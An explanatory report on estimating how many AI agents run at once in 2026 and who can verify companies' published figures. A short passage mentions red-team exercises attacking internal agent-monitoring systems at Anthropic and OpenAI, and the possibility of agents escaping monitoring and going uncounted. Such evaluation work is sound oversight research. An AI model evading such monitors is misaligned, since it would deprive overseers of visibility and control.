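| Agents | Speed compared with one agent | Work per agent compared with a lone agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 to 5 times | 32% to 50% |
| 100 | 10 to 25 times | 10% to 25% |
| 1,000 | 32 to 126 times | 3% to 13% |
| 10,000 | 100 to about 630 times | 1% to 6% |

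For the Navier–Stokes proof, Ord's estimate would mean that 10,000 agents did in 88 hours what one agent would do in one to just over six years, but used 16 to 100 times as many agent-hours. A thousand agents would have taken 12 to 18 days and used between a third and half as many agent-hours as the 10,000. Brown's suggestion that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well therefore fits Ord's estimate if a two-week delay hardly matters.

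Speed can still matter a lot. Even if a lone agent could have found the proof in a year or more, OpenAI would have replaced the model long before then. Brown's 10% may be a fair division of credit for the mathematics, but without a large group of agents, the proof probably wouldn't have been found that September.

The same formula gives another reason not to treat Third Moment's 41 years as a measure of output. If its 10,000 agents all worked on one problem for 36 hours, they would achieve as much as one agent could in five months to 2.6 years. If they analysed thousands of unrelated datasets, λ could be close to 1, and 41 years would be a fair estimate of how long one agent would take to do the same work, though it still wouldn't measure human work.

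All of these calculations extrapolate far beyond Ord's estimate. OpenAI used a stronger model than GPT-5.6 Sol for the proof, and a value of λ that fits small groups may be too high for 10,000 agents. The benefit of adding agents also depends on the task. Pang finds that running agents in parallel still helps when adapting an app for other languages, because the job splits into many small, clear pieces. When each step depends on the one before, extra agents spend most of their time waiting.

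AI research is probably somewhere in between, since researchers can run many experiments at once but still have to wait for the results. Brown doesn't expect groups of agents to speed it up a hundredfold any time soon, though he hasn't ruled out a threefold speedup. By Ord's estimate, tripling the speed takes five to nine times as many agents, and a hundredfold increase takes between 720 and 10,000 times as many. Understanding AI suggests that λ may be higher for AI research than Ord's range, because it involves long tasks on which agents can check their progress.

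### Why record runs are rare

Companies announce the runs that worked and have little reason to publicise one in which 10,000 agents found nothing. In September, OpenAI's agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they attempted, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Most of the rest went on problems for which OpenAI announced no solution. Some of those attempts ended early because OpenAI moved the agents, so they don't show that the model would have failed. But getting one famous result still involved a good deal of work on other problems.

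The Navier–Stokes run also relied on an unreleased OpenAI model and a budget that few organisations would spend on one question. The proof came from a group of 10,000 agents running together, which is far from normal even at OpenAI. The company's September post on researchers' use of agents gives four or more agents at once as an example of highly concurrent work.

Yet the Navier–Stokes run was not especially large compared with all the agent work at a leading AI company. The 30,000 agents running at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August would accumulate the same 880,000 agent-hours in about 29 hours, if waiting agents count. Averaged over a year, the run is equivalent to only about 100 agents running continuously. It was unusual because so many agents worked on the same problem, whereas agents at Anthropic and elsewhere are spread across many smaller jobs. A typical turn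 in Claude Code ends within a minute.

Most companies would struggle to use a large group of agents well even if they could afford one. In Wroblewski's notes, Pang says computing capacity is the next bottleneck after tokens, because every coding agent needs somewhere to build and test its work. Cramer says human attention is now the limit at Sentry, where Junior places questions and finished code changes in an inbox for people to review. Building Junior took a team of five and thousands of hours, and Cramer thinks most companies shouldn't try to build their own.

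## How many agents run at once in the world?

Nobody seems to publish a worldwide count of agents running at the same moment. The published totals count people who use agents, agents that companies have set up, or accounts on a platform. Estimating the number of running agents from these totals requires guessing how much each user's agents run. In July 2026, OpenAI's two main agent products had 10 million weekly users. If each user's agents ran for a combined average of one hour a day, about 417,000 agents were running at a typical moment. That estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

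### Why nobody can count them all

Model providers receive an agent's run as separate requests. If a provider receives 100 requests from one customer in ten minutes, they could come from one agent taking a step every six seconds or from 100 agents taking one step each. This is why Anthropic can't reliably group its customers' requests into sessions. A provider could count the requests its servers are processing at a given moment, but that count would include ordinary chats and leave out any agent waiting for a test to finish.

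Providers also can't always tell whether an agent is doing real work. Anthropic can't see whether the financial trades its model orders are carried out, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were security tests. Anyone making a worldwide count would have to decide whether to include agents working in a simulated office.

Adding up the providers' own counts would not give an accurate total. It would count an agent twice if the agent plans with one company's model and writes code with another's, and it would miss agents that run on private machines using open-weight models, which anyone can download.

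Companies also leave out some of the agents they could count. Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions excludes use through other companies' code editors, through software development kits, and in "headless" mode, where a single command starts the agent with one prompt. Much of this excluded use comes from automated tools with no person in the conversation. These tools can start many agents at once, so excluding them may affect counts of concurrent agents more than counts of users. The Codex figures also leave out automated runs, and Jellyfish's figures leave out subagents.

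OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, make it harder to say what "running" means. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), a dot is always on and watches its user's email and calendar for changes without waiting for a prompt. OpenAI announced on December 2 that dots were available on its $20-a-month plan, and more than 100 million people now pay for ChatGPT in some form. Suppose 10 million of them each keep one dot that works a total of 15 minutes a day. OpenAI could then truthfully report 10 million always-on agents, although only about 104,000 would be working at a typical moment.

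### Weekly users

The best-known totals count the people who use agents. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users on June 2. On July 9, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks such as spreadsheets and presentations, and soon began combining the two products in its user totals.

| Date in 2026 | Weekly users | Products counted |
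|---|---|---|
| June 2 | more than 5 million | Codex |
| July 21 | 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| around August 21 | 20 million | Codex, or both (accounts differ) |
| September 29 | more than 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) notes that the July total does not measure paying customers or the number of agents run. Someone who made one request that week counts the same as someone who ran ten agents all week. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, use of the two products rose about 2.5 times, while the number of users grew much less. The average user was therefore probably running agents more, though OpenAI may have measured use in tokens rather than hours.

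For August, Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) reports that the head of Codex announced 20 million Codex users. It also cites internal OpenAI data, obtained by CNBC, that put the company's coding and work agents together at about 20 million users. The two figures can both be exactly right only if almost everyone who used the work agent, ChatGPT Work, also used Codex.

TickerTrends, an outside tracker, found that Codex grew by 20.8% in the four weeks to August 10. By OpenAI's count, users increased from 6 million on July 12 to 10 million on July 21, a 67% rise in nine days near the start of that period. If TickerTrends tracked only Codex and measured it well, most of the new users must have come through ChatGPT Work.

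Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reports the latest total, more than 35 million users, from OpenAI's developer conference. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users across the company, so about 3% of them used one of the two agent products. That share may soon be harder to calculate, because OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes, according to Kantrowitz's *OpenAI*, an interview with the head of ChatGPT's consumer product. OpenAI will then need a rule for when a conversation counts as agent work, and a small change to that rule could add or remove millions of agent users.

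Anthropic has no comparable public total. According to Mediasat, it disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November but didn't separate consumers from businesses, and many may only chat with Claude. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and more than 1,900 of those brought in at least $1 million. A customer of that size could be running thousands of agents or sending millions of simple requests.

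### Agents per company

Surveys of companies count agents rather than people, but they include agents that are not running. The most quoted figure comes from Salesforce, a business software company that sells agents. Its *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027* (2026) reports that organisations use an average of 12 agents and expect to have 67% more within two years, for a total of about 20. The survey, run in October and November 2025, covered 1,050 IT managers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees.

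One of these 12 agents might be an assistant that answers customers' questions or a tool that schedules meetings. It can be in many conversations at once, or in none. Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index* (2026) describes Gemma, an agent that handles 60% of routine support requests at busy times for the jewellery company Pandora. If 1,000 shoppers an hour each talked to Gemma for six minutes, an average of 100 conversations would be in progress at once, but Pandora would list one agent in a survey.

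The average of 12 may also undercount existing agents. Law (2026), in *Salesforce*, describes the eye-care company Alcon, which built more than 900 agents in under a year because business and IT staff all made their own. An average of 12 across 1,050 organisations is 12,600 agents, and 14 companies like Alcon would account for all of them. Either such companies are very rare, or IT managers don't know about most of the agents their colleagues build. The second is plausible because only 54% of the organisations in Salesforce's survey had a central framework for overseeing agents.

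The *Agentic Enterprise Index* uses Salesforce's platform data rather than managers' memories. It follows businesses on the platform from February 2025 to April 2026 and finds that the average number of activated agents per organisation nearly tripled over the fiscal year. It includes only businesses that used agents in every month of the whole period, so companies that tried agents and gave up don't lower the average.

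The index also counts tasks that agents complete. As of April, the number completed each month was growing by 15% a month, which would multiply it by more than five in a year. By Little's law, multiplying the rate at which tasks are completed by their average length could show how many agents are running, but Salesforce publishes growth rates and shares, not totals and durations.

### Between 2% and 57% of organisations

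Surveys disagree even on how many organisations have any agents in production, meaning in regular use rather than in a trial. Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, a paper on the records that agents leave behind, sets five figures side by side:

- LangChain, with 1,340 respondents: 57.3%
- Forrester: 24%
- Deloitte: 11%
- MIT's Project NANDA: 5%
- Capgemini, counting only use at scale: 2%

Solozobov attributes the spread to different thresholds for "production". For example, a company with 5,000 employees might have one team using an agent to sort support tickets and another testing one for invoices. The company could correctly say that it has an agent in production but doesn't use agents at scale. Many large companies could be in this position.

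The result also depends on who responds. LangChain makes software for building agents, so people who already build them are probably more likely to answer its survey. Suppose agents are in production at 80% of companies that use such software and at 10% of all others. A survey would report 57% if two-thirds of its respondents came from the first group, but 17% if only a tenth did. If several engineers from the same company respond, the result is a share of people rather than of organisations.

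In Salesforce's survey, 83% of organisations said that most or all of their teams had adopted agents, a higher figure than in any of the five. Salesforce asked about adoption rather than production, and it counted agents built into purchased software. Respondents said that only 30% of their agents were custom-built in-house. A company can therefore count as having adopted agents after renewing a software licence, even if nobody uses the new feature.

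Even if these percentages agreed, they wouldn't help much in counting the agents running worldwide. Multiplying one of them by the number of companies gives the number of companies with at least one agent, and that agent might run all day or once a month.

### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, advertised 1.5 million registered agents in early 2026. The security company Wiz then found that the site's database was publicly accessible. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million agents belonged to only about 17,000 human owners, an average of about 88 each.

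Wiz's findings support both numbers as counts of database entries. It found about 1.5 million login tokens for agents, which matches the advertised total, and a separate table of just over 17,000 owners. Fortune (2026) and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* give the same figures, but both rely on Wiz, so neither is independent confirmation.

It is much less certain that the entries were agents. Moltbook did not limit how quickly someone could register accounts, so a short program could create millions. It also could not check that an account belonged to an AI, and a person could post as an "agent" by sending the site a simple request.

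The average of 88 accounts per owner may not be typical either. If three people had each registered 400,000 accounts, the other owners would have averaged about 18.

Wiz found 4,060 private conversations between agents. With two agents in each, at most 8,120 accounts had taken part, or about 0.5% of the total. The share of accounts that were active was probably higher, because agents could also post publicly without messaging anyone. The number of owners doesn't establish how many agents were running, because one person could have run several and many people may have tried the site once and left.

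In 2025 the market research company IDC forecast 1.3 billion AI agents by 2028, in research that Microsoft sponsored. At the 20 agents per organisation that Salesforce's respondents expect, that would take 65 million organisations, far more than the number in the world with 1,000 or more employees. The forecast only makes sense if it also includes personal agents and small firms, or if companies end up with far more agents than their IT managers expect. If each of the 1.3 billion agents were active 1% of the time, 13 million would be running at a typical moment.

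### An estimate for one product group

Weekly users are a better starting point than registered agents, because each of them at least used the product that week. For Codex and ChatGPT Work in July 2026, the calculation is:

10,000,000 users × 1 agent-hour per user per day ÷ 24 hours ≈ 417,000 agents

The one hour is an assumed average over all weekly users and all seven days, including days when a user didn't use an agent. The table also includes values ten times smaller and ten times larger, and two averages measured in other groups.

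| Agent-hours per user per day | Basis | Agents running at a typical moment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | assumption | 42,000 |
| 1 | assumption | 417,000 |
| 2.9 | average Claude Code user, 20 hours a week | 1.2 million |
| 10 | assumption | 4.2 million |
| 17.7 | OpenAI's research organisation | 7.4 million |

The last row uses the 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday that *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) gives for OpenAI's researchers, spread over a seven-day week. Ordinary customers use agents far less. Anthropic's figure of 20 hours a week is more relevant, and the company says it measures the time Claude Code was actively running, not the time people spent typing.

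Jellyfish's data from companies suggest a lower number. They imply about 1.4 agent-hours a day for the median user who reached four parallel agents, and less than a minute and a half a day for the median user who never ran more than one. Medians don't capture the effect of the heaviest users, but an average of one hour across all users looks high if Codex users behave like those in Jellyfish's data.

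Revenue is another check on the upper estimate. If each of the 10 million users ran agents for ten agent-hours a day, the total would be about 9.2 billion agent-hours a quarter. OpenAI brings in about $10 billion a quarter from everything it sells, according to Mediasat, so even at $1 per agent-hour these agents would account for nearly all of its revenue. At $18 per agent-hour, the minimum for Steinberger's project at API prices, even the middle estimate of 417,000 agents would use $16.6 billion worth of computing a quarter.

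Subscribers pay far less than API prices, and many of their agents probably use cheaper models or wait for part of the hour. Still, the check makes ten hours a day very unlikely and suggests the true July figure was more likely below one hour than far above it.

By September the two products had 35 million users. If the average had stayed at one hour a day per user, about 1.5 million agents would have been running at once. The actual number was probably lower, because new users tend to run agents less, and people who came for ChatGPT Work may only use it for an occasional presentation.

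All of these numbers are averages over 24 hours. If the July users had done all their work in the same eight hours, 1.25 million agents would have been running during those hours. Users live in many time zones, so the real peak would be between the average of 417,000 and 1.25 million.

Knowing the average running time per weekly user, including subagents and automated runs, would narrow the range more than any other missing figure. Plausible values for it differ by a factor of ten or more, while the number of users is uncertain by perhaps a few tens of percent. A weekly total from OpenAI would also be enough. For example, 70 million agent-hours divided by the 168 hours in a week gives an average of about 417,000 agents running at once.

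As with turn durations, a median would not be enough to estimate the total. Suppose 99% of the 10 million users each run agents for six minutes a day, and the other 1% each run them for 24.8 hours a day, adding together the time of agents that run in parallel. About 145,000 agents would be running at a typical moment, and more than 70% of them would belong to that 1%.

A worldwide estimate would also have to cover Claude Code, Cursor, Google's agents, the agents that companies build on providers' models, and everything that runs on open-weight models. Even the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August equal 7% of the estimate for 10 million Codex and ChatGPT Work users. The available evidence is consistent with a total of one or two million agents running at a typical moment in late 2026, but also with a total several times smaller or larger.

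### Traces that outsiders can count

Coding agents leave traces that anyone can examine without a company's logs. Many list themselves as co-author on their commits, and many projects contain a settings file for a particular agent. Anthropic's June study cites researchers who searched for these traces in 128,000 public projects on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. They detected coding agents in an estimated 16% to 23% of the projects by the end of October 2025. A follow-up with the same method found rates more than twice as high among projects created after that.

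Anthropic states in its main text that the share of GitHub projects with agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, but the follow-up result behind this claim, as a footnote describes it, covers only new projects. For example, if 20% of older projects and 45% of newer ones showed signs of agents, and newer ones made up a quarter of the total, the overall share would be about 26%. The overall share could have doubled if many older projects had also started using agents, but the comparison with new projects doesn't establish that.

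The method probably misses much agent use, as Anthropic acknowledges. Developers can turn off the co-author line or paste in code an agent wrote. The search covers only public projects, whereas companies keep most of their code private, and it can't detect agents that do office work. The method can also overcount, since a settings file may remain in a project long after its developers stop using the agent.

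Even a perfect search would only find projects that agents have worked on, which doesn't show how many agents run at once. A project where an agent fixed one spelling mistake counts the same as one where 20 agents work every night. Counting commits by the hour would give a closer estimate, but it requires knowing how many commits a running agent produces, and that varies widely between users.

Websites can count agents' visits, but these counts have similar limits. AI Agent Index's *Claude Code*, an entry in a catalogue of agents hosted by MIT, notes that traffic from Claude carries labels such as "Claude-User" and "ClaudeBot". Any program can copy these labels, and Anthropic doesn't publish fixed network addresses that websites could use to confirm a visit's origin. The number of visits is also a poor measure of how many agents are running, because one agent may open 50 pages on a site in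 a few minutes and another may run all night on a developer's laptop without visiting a website.

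## Who checks the published figures?

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic seems to have confirmed either company's figures for how many agents its staff run, or for how many hours. METR came closest in autumn 2026, when it examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, but it was studying the speed of AI progress, not the number of agents. Providers often can't confirm what customers say about their own agents. A few figures do have outside support, including the finding that a typical turn in Claude Code lasts about a minute or less.

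### From private logs to a published figure

The Codex paper explains its methods in unusual detail, so it is a good example of how such figures are produced. OpenAI's logs record the timing of each request to Codex and each response. Johnston and colleagues set the 30-second minimum for overlapping turns, applied it to the logs, sorted the users into groups and calculated percentages. Reviewers then read the paper, and OpenAI published it. Because readers can see the rule and the percentages but not the logs, they can object to the 30-second minimum but can't calculate the results for a ten-second one.

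Counting overlaps takes only start and end times, but many of the paper's other results depend on a model that reads the records. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini sorted customers' employees by department and seniority from their job titles alone. Another classifier labelled each request as developer work, general knowledge work or personal use, and each user received their most common label over 30 days. Johnston and colleagues compared these labels with the job titles of a small sample of employees. More than 90% of the engineers were labelled as developers, and more than 90% of the sales staff as knowledge workers. But a user with mixed work, such as a shop owner who spends half the month writing stock-keeping scripts and half on invoices, could end up in either group.

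When a single flagged request is enough for a user to be counted, a classifier's small errors can add up to a large one. Suppose the classifier mislabels one small request in 200 as an eight-hour job. Someone who sends four requests in a month has a 2% chance of being counted by mistake, and someone who sends 50 has a 22% chance. The share of users with an "eight-hour request" would then rise as people used Codex more, even if nobody asked for a big job.

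The researchers could not catch such mistakes by reading the requests, because OpenAI's system gives them only aggregated, anonymised results. In Anthropic's February study, Claude classified the tool calls, and privacy rules similarly kept staff from inspecting the underlying data. In Anthropic's tests on internal data, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement, such as 73% of tool calls, as upper limits.

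Anthropic's system also drops any group of similar actions that comes from too few customers. If a single company ran 10,000 agents on an unusual task, that task would not appear in the published results.

### Who wrote and reviewed the Codex paper?

The Codex paper has six authors, all of whom list OpenAI as an affiliation. Three also list a university: David Holtz (Columbia), Prasanna Tambe (University of Pennsylvania) and Aaron Chatterji (Duke). The paper discloses that Holtz and Tambe contributed as paid contractors for OpenAI. It names four reviewers, including Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, but does not describe what they could change.

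Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, objects that every number comes from the company that sells the product. Selective reporting is a more likely problem than false numbers, since OpenAI chooses which results to publish and which to put first. The paper's abstract reports that more than 10% of users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. The paper doesn't report until its fifth section that about two-thirds of OpenAI's customers never ran even two at once.

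Still, the paper includes that section, which describes parallel use among customers as "fairly minimal". It also discloses how few individual users had tried Codex and how much less the median employee used it than the heaviest users did, and it acknowledges that OpenAI is not a typical workplace. A company that only wanted to impress readers would have left these out. The appendices include the instructions for the classifiers, so critics can at least dispute the definitions.

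Privacy is a good reason to withhold customers' requests, which may contain confidential code, but a weaker reason to keep counts of agents uncheckable. A list of start and end times contains no code, and OpenAI could let an outside auditor run the calculation without reading any messages. Figures about OpenAI's own staff don't involve customers' privacy.

The involvement of academics in the paper offers some assurance. Economists who study how technology spreads can judge whether a definition makes sense, whether the statistics support the conclusions and whether the paper ignores earlier research. They also put their reputations at risk. But a co-author normally works with the data that the company provides, whereas an auditor would choose which records to examine. The academics can't vouch for logs that OpenAI never showed them, or for results that it chose not to pursue, and the paper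 doesn't explain whether they could have published against OpenAI's wishes. Other academics can't repeat the analysis, because Holtz and Tambe got their access through their work for the company.

OpenAI's September post on its researchers' use of agents has no outside authors. In it, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) points out that OpenAI chose the target, defined it and judged for itself whether it had met it, and that most of the evidence concerns spending and volume. OpenAI describes its measurements as preliminary and notes that the amount of code its teams write is easy to count but hard to interpret. It also leaves tasks with an uncertain outcome out of its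 charts of how often agents succeed. If agents fail more often on those tasks than on the others, the published success rates are too high.

### How definitions get lost in the press

News reports often repeat a company's figure without its definition. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), an article by Fortune's AI editor, reports that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its people work. But OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures how long the agents ran, not their output. By the rough conversion from OpenAI's survey of researchers, that running time is worth about three hours of a researcher's time.

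Anthropic's figure of 30,000 agents also lost detail when it was repeated. It is the number running at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The Romanian news agency Mediafax, citing the Associated Press, reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering in August. Readers could take this for the number of agents used over the whole month, which would be far higher if each ran for only an hour or two.

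Anyone can correct either mistake without access to private logs by comparing the news report with the company's own post. For most readers, this is the most useful check.

### What customers say about their agents

Providers like to publish their customers' successes. Salesforce, for example, says that an agent handles 60% of routine support requests at busy times for the jewellery company Pandora. It is unclear whether anyone checked this figure against the logs. Salesforce runs the platform, so it can presumably count the conversations that the agent finished. But the percentage also depends on how many requests went to human staff, perhaps by phone or email, and on which requests counted as routine. Pandora is more likely to know both. If the agent finished 600 conversations in an hour, that would be 60% of 1,000 routine requests but 40% of 1,500.

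Figures from a company that builds its own agents on a provider's model are even harder to check. Anthropic can't link its customers' requests into sessions, so it couldn't count the agents to confirm a claim like Third Moment Research's 10,000. It could check how many tokens the customer paid for, which would show whether the claim was plausible. But a trillion tokens could come from 10,000 agents or from 1,000 agents that each read ten times as much.

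Anthropic also admits that its method can't distinguish an agent at work from one in a test. And an agent can look unsupervised to Anthropic when the customer has people checking its output afterwards. Anthropic's data therefore can't show whether a customer's claim that its agents worked for two days "without human involvement" is true.

Providers have little commercial reason to check customers' figures more closely. An impressive figure advertises the product, and if it turns out to be exaggerated, the customer takes most of the blame.

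### Checks that need no access to the company

Arithmetic is the easiest check, but it can only expose a contradiction, not confirm a figure. For instance, comparing Anthropic's 30,000 agents with its billion monthly decisions shows that both numbers could be right, but both could still be wrong. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from another Anthropic figure, that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, provided a line of code is worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagree, and although Claude checked the mathematics, no person other than Kwa did. The argument also relies on Anthropic's factor of eight and provides no way to check it.

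Records from customers' own use are much better evidence. Jellyfish Research combines Claude Code activity records with GitHub data and reports a median turn length close to Anthropic's. Most turns are also short in the session logs that Baumann and colleagues analysed, which are public, so anyone can repeat the count. The length of a typical turn is therefore one of the few published figures that outsiders can check against both a separate measurement and open data.

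The support is limited because Claude Code itself produces the activity records that Jellyfish Research uses. Outside analysts will miss anything the program doesn't report, which apparently includes subagents inside a session. GitHub's data come from a different system, so they can confirm that code appeared, but not how many agents wrote it. Neither source covers agent use inside OpenAI or Anthropic, where it is heaviest.

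Anyone can inspect the traces that agents leave in public code, but those traces can only confirm that agents worked on a project, not how many ran at once.

A filing for a stock market listing carries more legal weight than a blog post, because the company and its directors can be sued over false statements in it. Press reports on Anthropic's filing give its revenue and customer numbers but don't seem to mention a count of agents. Even if the filing contained one, the auditor's opinion would normally not cover it, because auditors examine the financial statements and their notes, not usage figures elsewhere in the document. Audited revenue can still provide an indirect check, since it roughly limits how much agent work customers can be paying for, but it doesn't cover the agents that a company runs for itself.

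### METR's review of Anthropic's data

METR has seen more than any other outsider so far. On November 5, 2026, it published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR used internal data Anthropic provided between mid-August and late October, and interviewed employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

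The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the data it saw. The summary includes spending on agents over time, lines of code, pull requests, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, but not the number of agents running or how long they ran. METR may have seen those figures too, since Anthropic redacted the detailed version of the list.

Spending on agents would be a useful starting point for checking a count. If an evaluator knew that a platform's agents had used $10 million of computing in a month and that one running agent typically cost $10 an hour, they could estimate a million agent-hours, or about 1,340 agents running on average. A published count of 30,000 would suggest that most of the agents were idle or that the cost per hour was much lower. METR's public report doesn't include this kind of calculation.

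The redactions went well beyond that list. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and show competitors how to go faster.

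That may be a fair reason, but readers then have to trust METR instead of checking for themselves. Some trust is reasonable, because METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, and it can disclose that Anthropic cut something and whether a conclusion depends on what was cut. But METR isn't completely independent. It acknowledges on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens for its research. It can study unreleased models only if the companies keep giving it access.

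METR's other recent reviews don't fill the gap. Its list of updates for 2026 consists largely of reviews of risk reports, tests of new models and attempts to defeat the systems that monitor agents inside the companies, and none of the titles mentions a count of agents. METR's reviews can still affect what a company publishes. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) issued an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make.

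If a company counts agents from the same records that it uses to monitor them, an agent that escapes the monitoring could also be missing from the count. One METR employee spent three weeks in the spring attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring, and in October METR reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both exercises found new weaknesses.

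### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company, and the first have started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by October 15, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. McCandlish describes this arrangement as separate from METR's November assessment.

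The six may examine risks, incidents and the company's practices, but not customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it hides. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

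With that access, evaluators could probably check the figure of 30,000 agents. They could pick a random moment, ask the platform for a list of the agents it counts as running, and draw 400 at random. If 160 had done something in the previous five minutes, about 40% of the agents, or 12,000, would be active by that standard. A sample of 400 has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the true number would probably be between 10,500 and 13,500. This wouldn't require customer data, because the agents work for Anthropic's own staff.

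Neither METR nor Anthropic seems to have announced such a check, and evaluators looking for dangerous behaviour may have higher priorities. They could not check customers' use of Claude Code in the same way, because those records are presumably among the customer data they can't see.

Anthropic's other partners have less freedom than METR, which has the highest of the three levels of access Anthropic is developing. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level and needs approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, so its work doesn't cover agent counts.

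Accenture's role has drawn more criticism. Its AI business, Faculty, is to test models and assess whether they behave as intended. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture have had a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. A firm that earns money helping clients adopt Claude would gain if those clients believed everyone else was running thousands of agents.

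OpenAI has made a similar commitment, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reported in October that the company had not yet presented its own plan. Both companies had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to Reuters, although Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks, but admits that the parallel isn't perfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority that can demand documents and impose penalties, while METR's six people are there because Anthropic agreed to have them.

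### Would new rules make the counts checkable?

In its September post, OpenAI argues that the law should go further than it does now and require it and other companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its own successors. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules at the same time. The tracking requirement remains a proposal, although OpenAI has kept publishing figures voluntarily. Anthropic has also called for better measurement and public reporting.

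A duty to publish figures would not ensure that anyone checks them. OpenAI's post doesn't specify which figures the law should require or who would check them. If each company could still choose its own definition of a running agent, the public would get regular figures with the same uncertainties as the 3.1 agent-workdays and the 30,000 agents. A common definition would help even without checks, because readers could compare companies and notice sudden jumps.

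Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have also signed an accord at the White House that commits them to using independent external auditors. The accord is voluntary, so how much it helps in checking agent counts will depend on what the companies let the auditors see. The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI companies, but it is unclear whether the agency will examine usage figures.

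A proposal in the US Congress would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but it is not yet law. The evaluators would not need a company's invitation. They could verify a count if the law gave them access to usage logs and someone asked them to check.

Congress could act sooner by seeking information that already exists. thezvi supports a suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted METR report and whatever else the company knows about the acceleration. That could show whether METR saw figures on running agents, but the figures would not become public unless Congress released them.

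Researchers have proposed technical ways to make agents easier to count. In 2024, Chan and colleagues, cited in Anthropic's February study, assessed how agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring could make agents more visible. An identifier is a label that an agent attaches to everything it does, so a provider that receives 100 requests can tell how many agents sent them. An activity log would also record when each agent started, acted and stopped, which is enough to calculate the peak and average number of agents running at once.

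This is the only one of these proposals that addresses why providers can't count their customers' agents. It is still at the research stage, and in February Anthropic called for companies to work together on ways to link requests into sessions. The method also depends on customers labeling their agents honestly. A customer could give a hundred agents the same identifier, or give one agent a new identifier for every request and appear to run a hundred. Providers could prevent some of this by issuing the identifiers themselves when a session begins, but a customer could still start 10,000 sessions that do nothing useful. If an agent used several companies' models, those companies would have to agree on a shared format and compare records. An agent running on a private machine with an open-weight model would not need an identifier.
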